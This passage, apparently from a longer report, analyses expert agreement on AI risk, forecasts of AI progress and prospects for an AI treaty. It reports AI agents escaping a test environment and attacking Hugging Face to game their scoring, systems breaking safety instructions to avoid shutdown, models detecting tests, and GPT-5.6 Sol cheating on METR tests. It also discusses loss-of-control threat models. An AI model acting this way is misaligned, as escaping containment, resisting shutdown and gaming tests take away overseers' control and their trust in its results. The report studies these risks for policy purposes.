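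On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, asked its president to treat AI as an emergency. OpenAI had recently announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. The mathematicians wrote that AI now worked at the level of the best mathematicians in many parts of the subject. They thought it "highly likely" to be comparably strong in areas such as cybersecurity and the development of biological agents, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. They argued that AI was probably more dangerous in these areas than the public realised. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of the signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies.

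The letter's signatories are well placed to judge the mathematics, but their inference about biology is weaker. A computer can often check a formal proof quickly, while a biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to test a method. Developers can therefore give an AI system far more practice at proofs than at growing viruses. The letter also doesn't show how many mathematicians accept the inference, because it recorded only agreement. Almost 200 researchers eventually signed, but the Royal Society has roughly 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members across all the sciences, and the letter doesn't show what the others think.

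### Systems that act against instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to trick it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

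Earlier that month, the UN panel had warned that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. It added that evidence of violations was accumulating. In laboratory experiments, for example, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to stop people from shutting them down.

Engineers cannot give such a guarantee because they do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the model does well on its training tasks, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Testers can find violations but cannot show that none remain. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

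In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* warned that no existing technique could provide quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. This agreement is notable because the report acknowledged continuing disagreement on several major questions. But the lack of a guarantee does not show that serious violations are likely. Most businesses manage even though no employer can guarantee that its staff will follow instructions. Outsiders also struggle to estimate how often AI systems disobey because, as the United Nations report notes, government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share.

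Researchers disagree about what the violations mean. In Fortune in October 2026, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, treated the recent incidents as engineering failures. On this view, a developer whose agents escape has built an insecure test environment or chosen a bad goal, and can correct the mistake.

LeCun has argued for years that language models cannot plan or understand the physical world well enough to escape human control. He also thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by gradually improving the design.

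The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, agrees that weak computer security contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. But its newsletter *AISN #78* also attributes the attack to misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals or uses methods that people do not want. According to the newsletter, AI systems have long cheated to complete tasks, and more persistent ones could cause a catastrophe.

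If LeCun is right, such incidents should become rarer as developers gain experience, as crashes did in aviation. If the Center is right, more capable agents will find more ways around their instructions, and better isolation will only delay the problem. The Hugging Face attack weakens LeCun's argument about domination, because the agents attacked a company to get a better test score, which required no desire for power. But it doesn't refute his argument about engineering, since developers can learn from a failure they survive. That argument would fail only if a system caused damage that nobody could repair. A rise in disclosed incidents can't show who is right, because companies may be reporting a larger share of them.

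Both sides have interests. LeCun founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, and Bengio founded LawZero, which works on safer AI.

Researchers can support the same response to containment failures without agreeing on what causes them. In a letter on 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists asked for an international body to standardise how developers contain AI systems and to keep a record of failures (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They want developers to report every security incident in which containment fails, and they want the public eventually to see the reports. Someone who blames poor engineering could sign this as readily as someone who fears misalignment. The letter is good evidence that concern about containment extends across the AI and security communities, but it does not show how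 many signatories expect anything worse than containment failures. Hinton and Bengio have also signed many earlier letters, so adding up signatures from different letters would count some people several times.

### Losing control of AI altogether

Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. An agent that breaks out of a test and then gets switched off does not meet this definition. To cause a lasting loss of control, a system would need the ability to escape, a reason to resist correction, and enough skill to keep people from stopping it. Researchers have seen parts of this sequence in tests and incidents, but never the whole.

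The UN panel writes that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. It also warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Its executive summary does not give a probability or mention extinction.

The January 2025 edition of Bengio's safety report described the disagreement more openly. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, others thought it was likely, and a third group thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings, although experts still disagreed on some questions. Published before the attack on Hugging Face, it judged that AI systems at the time were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. In September, the AI safety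 researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, whose answers fell into two clusters: those who saw AI as a tool that people can control, and those who saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

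Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the main arguments for expecting a loss of control. According to this argument, AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

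Field suggests that explaining the concepts more clearly could help. But people may learn the concepts because they already worry about AI, and someone who finds the basic argument far-fetched has little reason to learn them. The percentages are also rough, because the survey had only 111 respondents.

The news site Cybernews ran a more recent but no larger survey. In early October 2026 it asked 103 researchers whether an AI system that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Respondents who called the risk plausible were making a much weaker claim than that they expected it.

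### What the surveys show about extinction

AI Impacts asks a much larger group of researchers about the worst outcomes. It invites everyone it can reach who has published in six leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they study safety. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so respondents answered before the incidents of 2026. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

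Respondents to one question estimate the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. An answer of 10% is therefore the chance of either outcome, not of extinction alone.

| | Third survey (October 2023) | Fourth survey (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
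| Respondents in the results | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median answer to the general question | 5% | 10% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings combined |

In the fourth survey, the average answer was about 18%, well above the median, because some respondents gave very high figures. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more, while almost half put it below 10%.

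The median doubled between the two surveys, but opinion may have changed much less. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%. Only 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave 10% or more, so the combined median would have fallen below 10% if two dozen of them had given lower figures. A small change in who replied could have the same effect.

The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for those asked about any cause. These estimates are inconsistent, since one cause cannot be more likely than all causes together. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

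Many critics worry that researchers who fear AI are more likely to answer the surveys. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors six parts in pictures*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, one commenter calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance would represent only about 20% of the field. By the same calculation, the 51% in the fourth survey would shrink to about 26%, still a large minority.

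AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to expect a smaller bias. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents so that people with no special interest would take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit on seeing the questions about extinction. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the group. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they were more worried than average.

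AI Impacts' best evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the median of 5% is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median. But this agreement also suggests that the figure may owe little to expertise, since a respondent with no idea might choose 5% simply because it sounds small.

In a 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that asking researchers about extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The question does invite people to take the possibility seriously, but respondents could answer zero, and being asked did not make most of them pessimistic.

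Researchers usually have no model behind these percentages, so they can't check them the way chemists checked their estimates of ozone loss, by rerunning a model with a new reaction rate. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. AI Impacts also accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but argues that they are still useful because they disprove the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried.

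### Researchers who put present harms first

Some researchers object to the attention that extinction receives. In March 2023, after an open letter asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues published a reply. They argued that the letter ignored harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They also argued that talk of powerful future machines obscures the responsibility of the companies that decide what to build and where to use it.

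Researchers have a good deal of evidence for present harms. The United Nations report describes the spread of AI-generated sexual abuse material and links chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Researchers do not agree on every present harm, and the evidence on jobs is mixed. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

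Many other AI researchers seem to share these priorities. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, but only 46% had that level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Only 4% of the people they invited took part, a lower rate than in AI Impacts' surveys. The results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

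Critics also claim that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is fairly strong evidence about the public, but it does not show how governments divide their time or how funders divide their money.

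Gebru and her colleagues wanted binding rules that would force companies to be open about their systems and accountable for the results. A government that counted them simply as sceptics would misread their position.

### Which claims have reached hazard agreement

| Danger | Does it exist? | What causes it? | How large is it, and when will it come? | What would reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
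| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes, with documented cases | Broad agreement | Disputed, since AI helps defenders too | Better defences, but no agreed limit on AI |
| Biological attacks using AI | Broad concern, mainly based on tests | Broad agreement on how AI could help | Disputed, since attackers also need practical skill | Safeguards, though users can remove them from downloadable models |
| Systems acting against instructions | Yes, in tests and real incidents | Agreement on the weakness, dispute over what lies behind it | Few reliable figures | Better containment, but dispute over whether it is enough |
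| Loss of human control | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | More research, but no agreement on slowing down |
| Extinction | Disputed | Disputed | Guesses with no shared method | The same as for loss of control |

Researchers have reached hazard agreement, as defined for ozone and climate, on cyberattacks and on the limited claim that AI agents can disobey instructions and do damage. The claim about agents qualifies because it is compatible with both LeCun's view and the Center for AI Safety's. Agreement on biological misuse is less clear. Most researchers seem to accept that AI could help an attacker, but they have not established that its help would decide whether an attack succeeds.

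AI researchers do not agree that there is a danger of humans permanently losing control of AI. A large minority of them, and perhaps a majority, consider it a serious possibility, but agreement that a danger deserves attention is weaker than agreement that it exists. Nobody has yet observed a permanent loss of control, just as nobody had observed any ozone loss from CFCs in 1974. Chemists could at least measure the individual reactions in a laboratory, but AI researchers cannot yet test most of the steps that would lead to a permanent loss of control, especially those that depend on systems nobody has built.

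AI researchers agree more on studying the dangers than on limiting AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% of researchers in its own survey wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% of those surveyed in 2016. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 72% wanted more safety research. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

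Some campaigners want scientific agreement to be a condition for building the most powerful AI systems rather than for restricting them. In October 2025, Bengio, Hinton and many public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

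Researchers also agree on some dangers earlier than others. For cyberattacks, February 2026 is a cautious date for agreement, because experts may have agreed before they published their assessment. For agents that disobey instructions, the UN report gives a date of July 2026. As of December 2026, ten months have passed since the first date and five since the second without a binding limit. Researchers have not yet agreed about loss of control, so the delay cannot be measured yet.

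## Where forecasts of AI progress differ and why it matters for a treaty

Governments took two and a half years to adopt the Montreal Protocol after deciding to negotiate limits on CFCs, and it entered into force sixteen months later. If talks on AI began in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, a treaty would bind its first members near the end of 2030. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027, years before such a treaty could apply. Others don't expect AI to match skilled professionals until about 2050, roughly two decades after the treaty would take effect.

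### What the forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the earliest dates. In April 2026, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the group added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up research, and moved its dates slightly earlier.

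The group's November update covers two later milestones, a superhuman AI researcher that could take over AI research and a top-expert AI that could do all white-collar work. All the group's forecasters thought the first would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

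In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
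| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates, both forecast in the same month, are four years apart, which shows how much a definition can matter. The weaker milestone requires a system to pass several tests on a computer, while the stronger one also requires it to assemble a model car.

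Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. The institute's definition of AGI is about as demanding as the AI Futures Project's definition of top-expert AI, since both cover nearly all office work. The institute's panel answered before the latest evidence on AI research came out in November, but that evidence moved the forecast of the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland by only about three years, from 2030 to 2027. The panel's median also assumes that AGI will arrive this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%.

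Forecasters probably disagree most about what happens after AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to build better AI so quickly that the other milestones soon follow. Someone who thinks AI must learn law or management slowly, from experience in real workplaces, could accept an early date for coding and a late one for everything else. One forecaster who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did but top-expert AI later.

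Some forecasts are too vague to compare. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction but says it should be more precise, and works out for itself what would prove the prediction false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no date and treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

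### How METR computes a time horizon

Many forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly programming tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For example, a person takes about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier and about four hours to train a robust image model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

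METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The number k measures how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. But the longest tasks it could complete 80% of the time took people only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting both figures into the formula gives a k of about 0.58. With that value, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and about 30% of twenty-hour ones. It would also often fail if a company left it to do a morning's work unsupervised.

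### Why the doubling time depends on the start date

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters usually describe the trend by how long the horizon takes to double. METR found a doubling time of seven months when it fitted the trend to models released since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months when the fit starts in 2024. The horizon grows a little more than threefold a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second.

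METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. AI would get there in spring 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower rate.

A forecast based on a longer series of data is less affected by a few odd results, but a shorter series is better if something has really changed. One such change came in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. But several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*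 found a similar problem with Anthropic's own estimates. The speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which model marks the start of the faster trend.

The most recent measurements are the least certain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. At the faster rate, AI would take thirteen months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate a horizon accurately, but only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. It therefore called results above 16 hours unreliable.

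Cheating by a model can make the measurement less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those attempts, and did not trust either figure.

In November 2026 METR published a new set of measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models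 produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside a company. He used figures that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on their employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

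In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research estimated a much smaller gap, with horizons on AI companies' internal tasks only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. It also estimated that this gap was not growing quickly. Part of the difference may come from whom METR times. It times people with general programming skill, and Naam says an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, Naam's gaps shrink to factors of about four and three.

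Even a 33-fold gap would delay AI by only five doublings, or twenty months if each takes four months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Five months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will be wrong by many years. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) adds some support, since Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

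### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The earliest forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of this loop so far, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before.

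METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that is right and the pace exactly doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be working about 1.2 times as fast as before.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, saying the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and individual gains shrink across a company because AI speeds up only some of the work. If a 100-day research project is half coding and half waiting for experiments, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 days, so the company speeds up by a factor of only 1.8.

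Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also considered some of these explanations and concluded that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing it would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

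METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. The doubling on tests is therefore fairly credible. How much AI contributed to it is much less certain, and so is whether progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

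### A threshold that nobody can locate

Even with a perfect forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2028, governments would not know where to stop, because nobody can name the capability, or the amount of computing power, at which people would lose control of an AI system. This is threshold uncertainty, which made groups of students stop cooperating in the poker-chip experiments.

In those games, every country's emissions add to the same total, but a single developer could cross a dangerous AI threshold alone. Suppose two states can improve their best system step by step, and each step is worth 1 point to the state that takes it. Control will fail at one of the next hundred steps, each equally likely, and both states will then lose 1,000 points. The leading state gains 1 point from its next step but adds a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10, so it should stop even if it cares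 only about itself.

If the leading state's government thinks there is only a 5% chance that such a threshold exists, the expected loss falls to 0.5 points, and the government takes the step. A very large possible loss can deter a government that doesn't know where the threshold is, but only if it thinks the danger is likely enough. Disagreement among researchers about whether people could lose control of AI may therefore obstruct a treaty more than disagreement about dates does.

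The state that is behind has even less reason to stop. In this example it adds no risk by catching up, since the leader has already taken the same steps safely. In reality it might add risk by being more careless than the leader, but its government is unlikely to think it is.

### Can a negotiated limit replace the unknown threshold?

Governments could agree on a measurable proxy for the danger. They might cap the computing power used to train one system, or require developers to stop when a system reaches a certain score on a test. Everyone would know where the limit was, even though nobody would know whether it was in the right place. If all the parties agreed to abandon their own restraint after a breach, a state considering going slightly over the limit would have to weigh a small gain against a new race. The negotiated limit would then work much like a known danger threshold.

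The students in the experiments could also propose targets, but there was no penalty for missing them and they didn't help much. A proxy is therefore likely to help only if other states can detect a breach and are willing to respond.

Proxies for AI capability also go out of date. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A cap that allowed 45 minutes of training in 2024 would now allow the same model to be trained 33 times. Large systems may not improve at the same rate, but a cap on computing power would have to fall over time to keep capability constant. A cap on CFCs did not have this problem, since a tonne of CFC-12 did no more damage in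 1998 than in 1987.

A limit based on test results would avoid that problem, because tests measure capability more directly, but developers and governments could dispute the results. If a treaty had set the limit at a time horizon of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been above or below it depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

Anthropic has already faced disagreement over whether a threshold it set for itself had been crossed. It planned to have strict security in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that point. METR then estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before (the index figure was 1.9, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8), and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed. A treaty would have to state whether a limit applies to the best estimate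 or to the top of the range.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure, perplexity, and asked other developers to publish it too (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text before the developer trains it further for particular tasks. It changes smoothly and doesn't depend on choosing a set of tasks. But it would miss much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, which came from that later training.

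A proxy can solve part of the cooperation problem because it lets states see who is keeping to the agreement. But it does not show where the danger begins, and a limit set in the wrong place could reassure governments while developers approached the real threshold.

### Forecasts that expire within months

The ozone projections also changed a great deal, but before the Montreal Protocol, modellers could compare what different controls would achieve. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so its dates don't show what any particular limit would change. Even if the dates prove accurate, they are less useful to negotiators than the ozone projections were.

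AI forecasts also go out of date much faster. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* noted that the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had slipped to 2028 by then. The group later estimated that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that this figure came largely from benchmarks and data centres, and that AI had sped up research by only 17% of what the scenario predicted. By November 2026, based on METR's findings, the group thought this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

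More data may not narrow the range of forecast dates. The AI Futures Project said that another year of evidence should, on average, reduce its uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". If progress slows, the possible dates spread over many more years.

Forecasts that cover only a few years are easy to check, whereas ozone negotiators could not wait a century to see whether their projections were right. If governments opened talks on AI in January 2027 and moved at the pace of the ozone negotiations, they would know whether a superhuman AI researcher had arrived that year well before they finished a treaty. That would help them revise a draft, but if the earliest forecasts are right, they would learn of the arrival too late to prevent it.

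## Who supports and who resists binding international limits on AI

Governments have not yet agreed to start negotiating limits on frontier AI, and as of December 2026 no treaty restricts what its developers may build. Many governments and the heads of some AI companies want more international oversight. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, rejects any international scheme to govern AI.

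### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not bind anyone yet, though lawyers often call it the first binding treaty on AI. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified. Because the convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, it could not have entered into force by December.

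The convention would not cap AI capabilities. Its parties must make sure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether to ban particular uses, but each party makes that decision for itself. The convention leaves out national defence and lets parties choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier AI. The European Union and Norway have declared that they will apply the main obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

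The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments improve their reputations by signing it, but ratifying would commit them to a conference of the parties that could gradually limit their freedom to write their own rules. The European Union had less to fear because it can meet the convention's requirements mainly through its AI Act. But slow parliaments may explain part of the delay. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer took three and a half years to enter into force.

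In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It is a forum for exchanging views and does not negotiate treaties.

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced a call for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed it. Red lines are things that no AI system should ever do or be used for, and the proposed examples included controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission. Governments have not agreed on a list.

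The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI, announcing in September 2026 a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

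Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which could leave a small drone strike to software. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported a more general statement by Xi that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides describe their understanding so loosely that it is far from a binding limit.

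### The autonomous weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for much longer than other uses of AI. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

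| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Informal talks among experts began in Geneva |
| November 2017 | A formal group of government experts met for the first time |
| 2019 | The group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which are not binding |
| December 2021 | Many states wanted to negotiate a treaty, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that resisted |
| March 2022 | Russia blocked the group's agenda soon after invading Ukraine, so delegates met informally |
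| November 2023 | The parties asked the group to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding |
| December 2023 | The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4 |

By September 2026, talks on autonomous weapons seemed close to a result. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that states had agreed on a draft text by consensus and that more than 70 of them were ready to negotiate a binding treaty. The institute campaigns for such a treaty, and agreeing on a draft is much easier than agreeing to be bound by it. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries then proposed that the convention's review conference start the negotiations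 in November.

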